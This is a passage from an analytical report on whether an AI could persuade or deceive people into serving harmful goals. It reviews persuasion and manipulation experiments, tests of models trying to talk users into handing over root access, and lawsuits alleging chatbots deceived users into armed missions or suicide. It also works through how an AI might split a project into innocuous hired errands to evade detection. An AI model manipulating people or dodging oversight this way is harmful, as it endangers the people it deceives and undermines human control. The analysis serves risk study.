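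The case also shows that plotters can sometimes disguise even the harmful act itself. But these plotters met the women in person and spent weeks preparing them, which an AI without a body could not do in the same way.

Recruitment for sabotage in Ukraine is a closer match, because the recruiter and the helper may never meet. Ukraine's security service says that Russian handlers use messaging apps to offer people quick money, and that many of those who accept are teenagers. Some knowingly set fire to army vehicles for the pay. Others apparently thought they were delivering something harmless when they were carrying a bomb.

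A third group knew about the bomb but not about the danger to themselves. In March 2025, an explosion in Ivano-Frankivsk killed a 17-year-old and badly injured a 15-year-old. According to the security service, the two had agreed to plant a bomb, and their handlers set it off remotely while they were carrying it. Payment partly replaced the persuasion that might otherwise have been needed to get them to knowingly agree to a serious crime, and deception hid the danger to them.

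Much of this evidence comes from one side in a war, and people under arrest have an incentive to say they didn't know what was in the bag. Still, it is the strongest evidence for the third view. Strangers who were never physically present got people to do extremely dangerous things without building a long relationship or winning them over to a cause. An AI could send the same messages, but the handlers also had an intelligence service supplying money and local contacts.

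### What limits this route

Helpers can refuse if something makes them stop and think. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that the maintainer of a software project had refused a request from an AI agent. Judging requests from strangers is part of a maintainer's job, so this case is weak evidence of how a courier would respond.

Helpers can also be suspicious of the wrong thing. The TaskRabbit worker and Luna's applicant both asked about the client, but truthful answers would not have revealed a harmful purpose. As more people work for AI agents, they may stop treating an AI client as a warning sign.

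Physical jobs give helpers better clues that something is wrong. A box can weigh too much for what is supposed to be in it, or a neighbour may come out to ask what the courier is doing there. An AI that isn't present may not know about this, so it can't prepare an explanation.

Identity checks on clients could help, but on RentAHuman the checks mostly apply to workers. YeckehZaare found that in 31% of listings, clients asked workers to prove who they were, and the website tells clients to check a worker's profile before choosing. In February, workers had no reliable way to tell even whether their client was human. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses proposals to give every agent an identifier that leads back to a responsible person, but notes that somebody can open a new account under a new identifier.

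Platform screening is weakest against the jobs this view describes. The seven rules caught listings whose wording revealed the problem. If every job is ordinary, a platform would have to notice that several belong together, and it would have little chance of doing so if the AI had posted them on different sites.

But dividing a project among more people also creates more chances for someone to fail or report it. Suppose a project involves ten jobs, and each person hired has a 90% chance of doing the job properly and a 1% chance of noticing something strange and reporting it. An AI that hires one person per job will probably fail, because all ten have to succeed. It can hire several people for each job so that only one of them has to succeed, but then more people could report it.

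| People hired for each job | Chance that all ten jobs succeed | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 99% | 26% |

Hiring thirty people at $25 each would cost only $750, so money is not the main obstacle. A report to the police would also do less damage than one about an openly criminal request, since they would learn only that somebody had paid for a slightly odd errand. But the figures also make the plan look easier than it would be, because they treat the jobs as separate. In practice, one person may need something that another has failed to deliver on time.

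Skilled helpers are harder to mislead because they often need to know what their work is for. A person can register a company without learning much about it, but an accountant who sets up the finances of a pyramid scheme is likely to recognise it as one. If the AI shows her only some of the accounts, she can't do the job properly and may well ask for the rest.

Deception also tends to fail over long jobs, but the operators at Oak Ridge kept working for months because they trusted their employer and had been told not to ask questions. An AI could try to earn that kind of trust by running a real business that pays regular wages, though this would take time and the business would have to bring in enough money to cover the wages.

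## What experiments show about AI persuasion and costly behaviour

Humans recruited the teenagers in Ukraine and the women in Kuala Lumpur. Researchers have studied what people do when an AI makes the request, in experiments that randomly assigned thousands of participants either to an AI designed to get something from them or to a comparison group. These experiments are much better evidence of cause and effect than a handful of criminal cases, but participants usually stood to lose only a few minutes, some privacy or a bonus of a few pounds.

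### Signing a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. They preregistered both, meaning they recorded their main plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most exciting result.

Each participant chatted for about seven minutes with one of several leading AI models about a cause such as nuclear disarmament or pig welfare. The researchers told the model to get the participant to sign a real petition without revealing that this was its aim. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Anyone who then agreed to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate page, accept emails from the organisation behind the petition and click a button. The researchers counted only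 people who completed all these steps as having signed.

In the first experiment, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher after persuasion than in the comparison group. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher, so roughly one person in five signed who would not have done so after a chat about recycling. The researchers also reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the effects in their own experiments were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages.

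Participants in the first experiment could also give the organisation some of a bonus of between 50p and £4. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave 4.9 percentage points more of it, or about 8p more each. Participants could also click the screen up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p a click, and those who had talked to the AI clicked an average of 2.3 more times. Clicking was the closest thing to work in either experiment, but it also produced the weakest result, which is no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

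### Changing minds and getting people to act

In the petition experiments, the methods that changed people's minds most did not also produce the most signatures, as they should have if the AI got signatures by changing minds. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation. The correlation between their effects on support for the petition and their effects on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The second compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18.

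These figures support only limited conclusions. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship harder to detect. And because the correlations compare strategies rather than individual people, they don't show whether someone whose opinion changed was more likely to sign.

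The content of the AI's messages provides better evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give people information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But the two kinds of instruction raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. So information did lead people to act, but no more than the AI's other strategies did.

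In one of the other strategies, the AI led people from shared values to stated intentions to a pledge, a quick version of the gradual commitment that cults use. This raised signing by 20.6 points, close to the average. Getting people to plan exactly when and where they would sign raised it by 21.2 points. The best strategy, at 23.7 points, let the AI choose freely among all the others. Seven minutes is too short for a real test of gradual commitment, but these results give no sign that the AI had found a special technique for getting people to act.

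The most important finding for recruitment is that the AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, whereas it changed opinions mainly among those who didn't. The analysis was exploratory, although Hackenburg and colleagues checked that this pattern wasn't simply because supporters' opinions had no room to rise.

This suggests that the AI was mostly mobilising sympathisers. If it had gained signatures by winning over opponents, most of the extra signatures should have come from people who started out unconvinced. Supporters who had never signed may only have needed an opportunity, which they had during the conversation because the form was one click away.

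That is encouraging for an AI with many sympathisers, but it is a poor guide to what they would risk. Someone who agrees with a petition but hasn't signed it probably hasn't got round to it, while someone who agrees with a campaign of sabotage is usually deterred by dangers such as prison, which remain even if they are reminded of their values. The researchers warn that the acts they measured, "while consequential, are relatively low-cost".

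### Giving up a bonus

Asking for money is a slightly harder test, because donors give up something they could have kept. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI competed with professional fundraisers. In three earlier experiments from the same project, which measured opinions, AI beat the winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers, usually by about five or six points, and ordinary people by eight.

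For the fourth, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, paying them £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, a persuasive AI or, in the control group, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

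People who talked to the AI gave 21p more on average than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more. The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5p or as high as 11.6p. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at between 11p and 18p.

Most of the gap between the AI and a canvasser came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI. This difference is probably more relevant to recruitment, because a helper either does the job or doesn't.

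In the opinion experiments, the AI also had the advantage of writing longer messages faster. It wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The donation experiment didn't slow the AI down, so some of its lead over the canvassers may have come from its writing speed.

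A £1 bonus is also easier to give up than money someone already has. In seven years of working with Save the Children, the canvassers' firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. That average excludes everyone who refused, so it isn't directly comparable with the £1 bonus, but it does show how little people had at stake in the experiment.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation, whether with the AI or a canvasser. Effects on opinions in the other three experiments also shrank over time, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

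### Losing money to bad advice

People in the petition and donation experiments could see what they were giving up. Other researchers have tested whether AI can lead people to act against their own interests without realising it, which is closer to deceiving them about what they stand to lose.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with either a human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both kinds of partner had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and the human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

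| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

People working alone got 70% of answers right. Bad advice from Claude lowered that by about 15 points, twice as much as bad advice from a human. People advised by Claude chose the wrong answer it argued for 46% of the time, but that figure overstates its influence, because people working alone were wrong 30% of the time. In a second experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers.

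The quiz takers stood to lose part of their reward, but none of them agreed to lose it. Those who accepted a wrong answer thought it was the one that paid, just as the courier with the box of books thought he had an ordinary job. The experiment therefore supports the view that an AI could mislead helpers, but it is not evidence that people will knowingly accept a loss.

Claude's deception also became less effective over time, with each further question reducing its success with wrong answers by about 1.6 points. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues looked at people who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, these people followed its advice 60% of the time instead of 73%. There was no such drop with human persuaders. This fits the earlier argument that deception suits a single errand better than a long job, although an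 AI that was wrong about half the time would be much easier to catch than one that lied once in 200 claims.

People may also be worse at noticing falsehoods on subjects they know less about. In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

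In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation with larger sums. They studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India who discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting people to prefer a risky fund, and told it either to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt and false urgency, or not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read one-sided information on cards instead.

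Afterwards, each participant could put money behind their decision:

- In the policy task, they could give up some or all of a bonus (£3 in the UK, $3 in the US) to a campaign group that supported their view.
- In the investment task, they could stake an extra £1 or $1 on the plan they had just made, and the researchers told them it might double, stay the same or halve.
- In the health task, they could trade part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement they preferred.

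The AI significantly affected what people did with their money only in the investment task, which was also the one where they could hope to end up with more. They could lose at most half of their stake, and if the three outcomes were equally likely, £1 would return about £1.17 on average, so investing was hardly a sacrifice. When people had to give up money for a cause, the AI was no more persuasive than the cards.

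The AI may still have affected donations, because the cards were also meant to persuade people and the experiment measured only what a conversation added to the cards' effect. But the result is much less dramatic than the one with the Save the Children canvassers, where the control group got no appeal at all.

In most tests, the model was about equally effective whether or not it was told to use manipulative tactics, even though in the policy conversations it used at least one such tactic in 30% of its replies when told to and 9% when not. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, but this may not be causal, since the model may have used guilt with the people who were hardest to convince.

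In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice while it secretly tried to steer them, for example towards spending more or revealing private details. On a scale of 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved about ten points towards the AI's aims when those were harmful, and hardly at all when they were well-meaning. The researchers suggest that people may already have agreed with the well-meaning aims, which left less room for change. They measured only beliefs, so the study doesn't show whether anyone went on to spend more. They also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which an AI with hidden aims led people towards harmful choices in financial and emotional decisions.

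Laboratory experiments can more easily test whether people will act against their conscience than whether they will risk prison or injury, because lying in a game is still dishonest. In experiments by Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues, people could earn more by misreporting the result of a die roll, and those who had first read AI-written advice encouraging dishonesty lied more. Knowing that an AI had written the advice didn't reduce this effect. But because lying earned them money, the advice may only have given people an excuse for something they were already tempted to do. Asking people to lie at their own expense would be a better test of persuasion.

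### Whether AI models will try

All these experiments used models that did as the researchers asked. An AI company can also train its models to refuse, and FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has built a test of whether they do, described in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). The testers tell a model to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement of serious crimes. A second AI plays the user, and a third judges from the conversation whether the first model tried to persuade.

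The companion paper, *It's the Thought that Counts* by Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025), found that many models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, though they always refused to help directly with the same things. In August 2025, Claude 4 Opus, a relatively cautious model, still tried to persuade people in around 30% of the most harmful cases.

In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues published *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, which found that results for different companies' models had diverged. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now almost never tried to persuade anyone to do something clearly harmful. Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly always tried, including on mass murder and human trafficking, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35% of cases. Gemini's rate changed so much between versions that these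 figures are a poor guide to later models.

The results also depended on how the testers set up the model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when they removed two sentences from its instructions, one of which told it to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate fell to about 25% when they let the model reason for longer.

Statements that undermine human control are especially relevant to an AI seeking help. One example is "You should grant me root access to the system"; root access would give the AI full control of a computer. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of the time on these statements and on conspiracy theories. A person might think little of typing in a password at an AI's request, but doing so could have serious consequences.

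The test measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds, so a model that tried every time might persuade nobody. The user is simulated and has nothing to lose, and the judge counts a clumsy argument the same as a brilliant one. The model also tries because a human has told it to, so the test is better evidence of how useful it would be to a human recruiter than of whether it would recruit people for its own aims.

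Kowal and colleagues reply that even a small success rate could do great harm when the subject is terrorism. They infer that success is possible from AI's effects on things like voting and belief in conspiracies, and acknowledge that nobody could ethically test this on people. It is reasonable to infer that success is possible, but this doesn't show how often an attempt would succeed.

### From a signature to a crime

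In order of what participants could lose, the main results on behaviour are as follows.

| Act | Most it could cost | Effect of the AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing charity money to one organisation instead of another | Nothing | 11 and 6 points more chose the AI's cause | Neutral AI chat |
| Signing a real petition | A minute, a name and an email address | 13 and 20 points more signed | Neutral AI chat |
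| Staking a £1 bonus on an investment plan | 50p | More people staked it | One-sided cards |
| Giving away a £1 bonus | £1 | 21p more per person | Neutral AI chat |
| Giving a £3 bonus to a campaign group | £3 | No significant difference | One-sided cards |
| Giving away a bonus of 50p to £4 | £4 | 5 points more of the bonus | Neutral AI chat |
| Accepting a wrong quiz answer | Part of the quiz reward, without knowing it | 15 points more wrong answers | People working alone |

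We can't tell from this table how quickly persuasion weakens as the cost rises, because the experiments used different models, causes and comparison groups, and the known costs go no higher than £4. The best clue comes from the first petition experiment, which varied the bonus at random. People with £2 or £4 gave about 12p more because of the AI, compared with 8p across all the bonuses. The extra amount rose with the bonus, but we can infer almost nothing from such small sums about whether an AI could persuade someone to give away their life savings.

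Suppose, with made-up figures, that 40% of people sign a petition after a neutral chat and 60% sign after talking to a persuasive AI. There are at least three ways to extrapolate from these figures to how many people the same AI would persuade to commit a crime that one person in a million would otherwise agree to.

- If the AI always adds 20 percentage points, it would persuade 200,000 people in every million, which is absurd.
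- If it always multiplies the odds of agreeing by the same amount, here 2.25, it would persuade just over one extra person in a million. An audience of a billion would supply about 1,250.
- If the conversation is worth a few pounds to the listener, it would persuade only those who were already within a few pounds of agreeing. For a crime that could mean ten years in prison, that might be nobody.

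All three fit the petition result equally well. Choosing between the last two would take measurements of serious acts, and nobody has made them.

Ethics is the main obstacle to testing whether an AI could persuade people to do seriously costly things. Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used small apparent losses as a stand-in. Even if such an experiment were permitted, it would need a very large sample to detect a rare effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an AI that raised agreement from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group.

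Participants also assume that a university or a well-known company won't let them come to harm. If an AI in a study asked them to do something that looked dangerous, many would guess that it was safe. They would see much less risk than they would outside the study, so the result would overstate how willing people are to do dangerous things for an AI.

The researchers also paid participants, typically around £12 an hour, and required them to finish the conversation to complete the study. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that this skips the first step of persuasion, getting people to listen. After allowing for that step, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. A popular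 chatbot already has its users' attention, but they come with their own questions and can close the window if it starts asking for favours.

Researchers could narrow some of this gap without endangering anyone by having an AI ask people to do worthwhile things that are increasingly demanding. It might ask them to give £1, £10 or £100 of their own money to a reputable charity, or to donate blood or join a stem cell register. If the effect halved with each step, that would be a first measurement of how persuasion weakens as requests become more demanding. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing large or recurring donations next, and the petition researchers suggest vaccination.

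A second study could separate persuasion from deception. An AI would recruit people for a dull task that takes an hour, telling half of them the truth and the other half that it takes ten minutes. Everyone would get a full hour's pay and could leave at any time. The difference in recruitment between the two groups would show how much the lie affected people's willingness to sign up. Researchers would then ask the misled group whether they would have agreed to an hour, which would give a rough measure of informed acceptance.

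Acts that go against conscience are harder to study. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and many were badly distressed. When Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2009, he stopped everyone at 150 volts, because most of Milgram's participants who went beyond that point had continued to the maximum voltage. Researchers could similarly stop an AI's request at an early step, such as agreeing to open an account in a false name, before anyone had done anything illegal. They would first have to show that taking this step predicted taking the later ones, and for serious crimes they have no experiment like Milgram's to test that prediction against.

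## People who took extreme actions after long exchanges with chatbots

A lawsuit in California alleges that a chatbot sent someone out armed to destroy a truck, without anyone having planned it. Researchers could not ethically test this in an experiment, so this case and a few like it are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether talking to software can lead people to take extreme actions. However, nobody controlled the conditions, and the parties dispute much of what happened.

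### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the death of his son Jonathan. Jonathan Gavalas was 36, lived in Florida and worked in his father's debt relief business. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025.

According to the complaint, he started using Google's chatbot, Gemini, that August for ordinary things like shopping and travel advice. Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* reports that this allegedly changed quickly. On 12 August he tried the voice version and told it that it was "way too real". The next day, Google introduced a feature that let Gemini remember past conversations, and two days later he upgraded to a plan that cost $250 a month.

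Jonathan's father alleges that Gemini then took on a persona his son hadn't asked for. It called Jonathan its husband and spoke as though it were influencing real events, such as deflecting asteroids from Earth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). Jonathan allegedly came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

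Gemini also allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a foreign agent and that federal agents were watching his house. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) quotes an exchange from the complaint in which Gavalas sent a photo of a car's licence plate, and Gemini replied that it was "running it now" and that the agents had followed him home.

The complaint alleges that on 29 September, Gemini sent him to a storage facility near the airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that was to be Gemini's body. It allegedly told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. He drove 90 minutes in tactical gear, armed with knives, but no truck came and he went home. Two days later, Gemini allegedly sent him back for a medical mannequin, but he couldn't get into the room. The robot and the mannequin seem to have been made up, but the Miami Herald notes that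 the companies and addresses were real.

The complaint alleges that Gemini then encouraged him to end his life, presenting death as a way for them to be together, even after he said he was frightened and worried about his family.

Google responded that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, that it told Gavalas it was an AI, and that it referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company said its models are "not perfect" and described the conversations as a long fantasy role play. The complaint, however, quotes Gemini answering "No" when he asked whether they were role-playing. Both accounts could be true of different moments in the two months of conversation. The complaint doesn't include full transcripts, but The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* reports that the Wall Street Journal has seen some of the chats.

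No court had ruled on any of these allegations by April 2026, when AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* was last updated. Google had not filed an answer or a motion, and the court had scheduled a first case management conference for 2 June. A trial might establish who said what, but there may never be one. According to Wisner Baum's *Gemini Lawsuit Against Google for Mental Health Harm & Suicide*, a page the law firm uses to find clients with similar claims, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five other suits. Those suits concerned Character.AI's chatbots, and the court filings contained no admission of liability.

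### What Gavalas thought he was risking

Gavalas risked his freedom by going to the storage facility in Miami with knives. Police had arrested him in January 2025 on a domestic violence charge, to which he pleaded not guilty. Chow reports that in September prosecutors agreed to drop the case if he met certain conditions, which included avoiding arrest and having no access to weapons.

He presumably knew that attacking a truck was dangerous and illegal. But if the allegations are true, he was acting on false beliefs. He thought he was rescuing a conscious being who loved him, which made the benefit seem enormous. He also thought the government was already after him, so he may have felt he had little more to lose by breaking the law.

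The alleged falsehood about his death was about what he would lose by dying, because he seems to have believed that he would go on living in another form. His fear shows that he wasn't certain of this. He didn't give informed consent to the trips to Miami or to his death.

The complaint's allegations are therefore better described as deception about reality, or as reinforcing a delusion (a false belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it), than as persuasion. Which it was depends largely on who introduced the agents, the robot and the truck. If Gemini did, it deceived him, but if he did and Gemini filled in the details, it reinforced a delusion he already had. The full transcripts would probably show which account is closer to the truth.

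There is little sign that Gemini was using him to pursue a goal of its own. The plan called for destroying a truck, but there was no truck to destroy. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that AI is "not an entity with a self purpose or agenda". That may be too broad a claim about every AI system, but it fits this one.

A language model can produce a story like this without a plan, because it writes what is likely to follow from the conversation so far. Once the conversation contains a captive wife and federal agents, the next reply will probably contain them too. The user's response then adds to the story, and a memory feature carries it over to the next day. A friend who heard the same things would probably have become alarmed and said so. Gemini evidently flagged the danger at times, if it gave him the hotline number as often as Google claims. Miranda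 Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told Chow that a chatbot's safeguards seem to become more fragile as conversations get longer.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Thongbue Wongbandue

On Christmas Day 2021, police found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he had come to kill the Queen. Over the previous three weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. Sarai replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and called it "very wise" when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen. In October 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

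Chail expected he might die, so he understood the main risk he was taking. But he also believed he and Sarai would be together after death, which made dying seem less of a loss. The plan was his own. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, and he had applied for jobs that might get him close to the royal family. The judge found that he had thought about killing before he became psychotic and lost touch with reality.

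Replika, a companion app that tended to agree with its users, reinforced a man's delusion and encouraged his existing plan to kill the Queen. The app had no goal of its own that her death would serve. Because he already had the plan, the case is closer to mobilisation than to changing someone's mind. Nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without the app.

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, and a stroke had impaired his thinking. In March 2025 he set off for New York to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he talked to on Facebook Messenger. That August, Reuters reported that the chatbot had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and given him an address. His wife tried to stop him from going. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, and died of his injuries three days later.

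He expected a train ride and a pleasant visit. For most people his age the trip would have carried little risk, and it was dangerous mainly because of his health, which the chatbot may have had no information about. Like the TaskRabbit worker, he believed a false statement about who he was talking to, but for him it was the whole reason to go. He was deceived about reality without being committed to a cause or having a long-standing delusion. Here too, the software had no apparent purpose. Meta had given it a flirtatious character, and such a character might plausibly invite someone to visit. A label in the chat identified the messages as AI-generated, but that evidently wasn't enough for a man in his condition.

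Two other cases may belong on this list. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother in Connecticut in 2025. He also mentions Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI had closed her account months earlier for "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered alerting the police. This shows she used a chatbot in connection with violence, but O'Brien reports no evidence that the chatbot gave her the idea.

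### How often chatbots meet delusions

In October 2025, OpenAI published the first large-scale estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. Its categories included psychosis and mania, a state of abnormally high energy in which people may take reckless risks. Others have since published their own estimates.

| Who counted | What they counted | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
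| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
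| Anthropic, January 2026 | Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's actions | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Danish psychiatrists, 2026 | Psychiatric patients whose notes described possible harm from a chatbot | 38 of about 54,000 |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are rare, and that a different method could change its numbers considerably. Anthropic used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The Danish figure is probably too low, because doctors don't routinely ask patients about chatbots.

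These figures don't measure how many delusions chatbots cause. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and at that rate 800 million users would include about 2.7 million people with the illness. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is well below that, so those could all be people who would have been ill anyway.

New cases are a better comparison. Roughly 27 in every 100,000 adults develop a psychotic disorder each year in countries where researchers have measured the rate. Among 800 million people, that would be more than 4,000 a week. Even if chatbots had no effect on mental health, thousands of users would become psychotic every week, and a few of them would do something terrible that the chatbot had appeared to approve of. The existence of such cases is therefore not convincing evidence that chatbots contribute to them, though an individual case can be convincing when the transcript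 shows an idea starting with the chatbot.

### Moving someone and directing a chosen person

If a chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people, some of them may do extreme things after talking to it, even if it has almost no power over any given user. Similarly, somebody wins a lottery almost every week, even though the organisers of a fair lottery can't make a particular person win.

Suppose that one user in ten million would do what Gavalas allegedly did. A service with 800 million users would have 80 such people, but the chance that any of them works at a particular laboratory with fifty staff would be about 1 in 200,000. An AI that needs only a few recruits, whoever they are, could make use of the 80, but they would almost certainly be no help to an AI that needs someone at that laboratory.

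We also don't know how often the same kind of story fails. If one person went to the rescue after Gemini claimed to be a captive, the success rate would be 1% if it had told 100 people that story and 0.001% if it had told 100,000. People who didn't act on the story don't appear in lawsuits. Google might be able to estimate how many there were, because its systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks, according to the complaint, and could presumably find similar conversations. His family's lawyer told O'Brien it wasn't clear whether those flags had ever led a human to review his most alarming conversations.

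To show that an AI could direct a chosen person, we would need to see it choose the person and the act beforehand, then succeed more often than chance would explain. In all three cases the user came to the chatbot, so the chatbot didn't select the person. Chail also chose his own target. Gavalas's case comes closest, because Gemini allegedly chose the place, the time and the task, and he went there twice. If the transcripts confirm this, Gemini directed him at least as far as the storage facility. No truck arrived, so nobody knows whether he would have attacked one.

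### Two ways to read these cases

Those who think AI could be dangerously persuasive can point out that all this happened by accident. Asahara needed years to bring his followers to violence, whereas Gavalas allegedly went from his first chat to an armed mission in under two months. His family's lawyer says he had no history of mental illness. An AI that was trying to get people to act could drop unpromising people early, keep track of what worked, and send the rest to real targets. On this view, even if Caplan is right about ten words, he may be wrong about two months of conversation.

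Sceptics can point out that all three men were vulnerable. Chail was psychotic and Wongbandue had had a stroke. Gavalas was going through a divorce, faced a criminal charge and had stopped paying his mortgage, and his father's complaint calls him a "vulnerable user". They were also poor helpers. Chail announced his purpose to the first police officer who asked. According to the complaint, Gavalas was frightened, thought that agents were following him, and died three days after his first mission.

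I think the sceptics are right about reliability, but their argument relies too heavily on the word "vulnerable". It is easy to find something wrong in a person's life after a disaster. Divorce and debt are common, including among people who work in laboratories and power stations. If a bad year is enough to make someone vulnerable, most people will be vulnerable at some point, and those who confide in a chatbot will tell it before they tell most other people. But we still lack evidence that a bad year is enough, since millions of people have one and talk to chatbots about it without ever setting out with a weapon.

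A confused and badly prepared person can still kill people if he only has to cause damage somewhere, so these cases are a serious warning about violence. They are less relevant to an AI that needs someone reliable, whether to turn a particular valve on a particular day or to keep a power station running for a year. A delusion strong enough to make a person accept terrible risks will often leave him unable to hold down a job or deal calmly with a guard. Members of Aum's inner circle believed extraordinary things and still ran laboratories, but they had one another to keep them working and to make the beliefs seem normal. As far as the complaint shows, Gavalas had only Gemini, which had allegedly told him to cut off contact with his father.

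## Whether persuasiveness comes with intelligence

The chatbots that Gavalas, Chail and Wongbandue talked to had no plan to recruit anyone. A far more intelligent system with such a plan would presumably do better, but people disagree about how much better. They disagree partly about what "intelligence" means, and partly about whether systems that get better at solving problems also get better at persuading people.

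### What the word covers

Some defenders of the persuasion scenario define "intelligence" so broadly that it includes persuasion. That definition doesn't show whether a system that proves theorems and writes software could also talk a technician into unlocking a door.

If intelligence means skill at well-defined problems, such as mathematics, programming and puzzles, researchers have to measure its link with persuasiveness.

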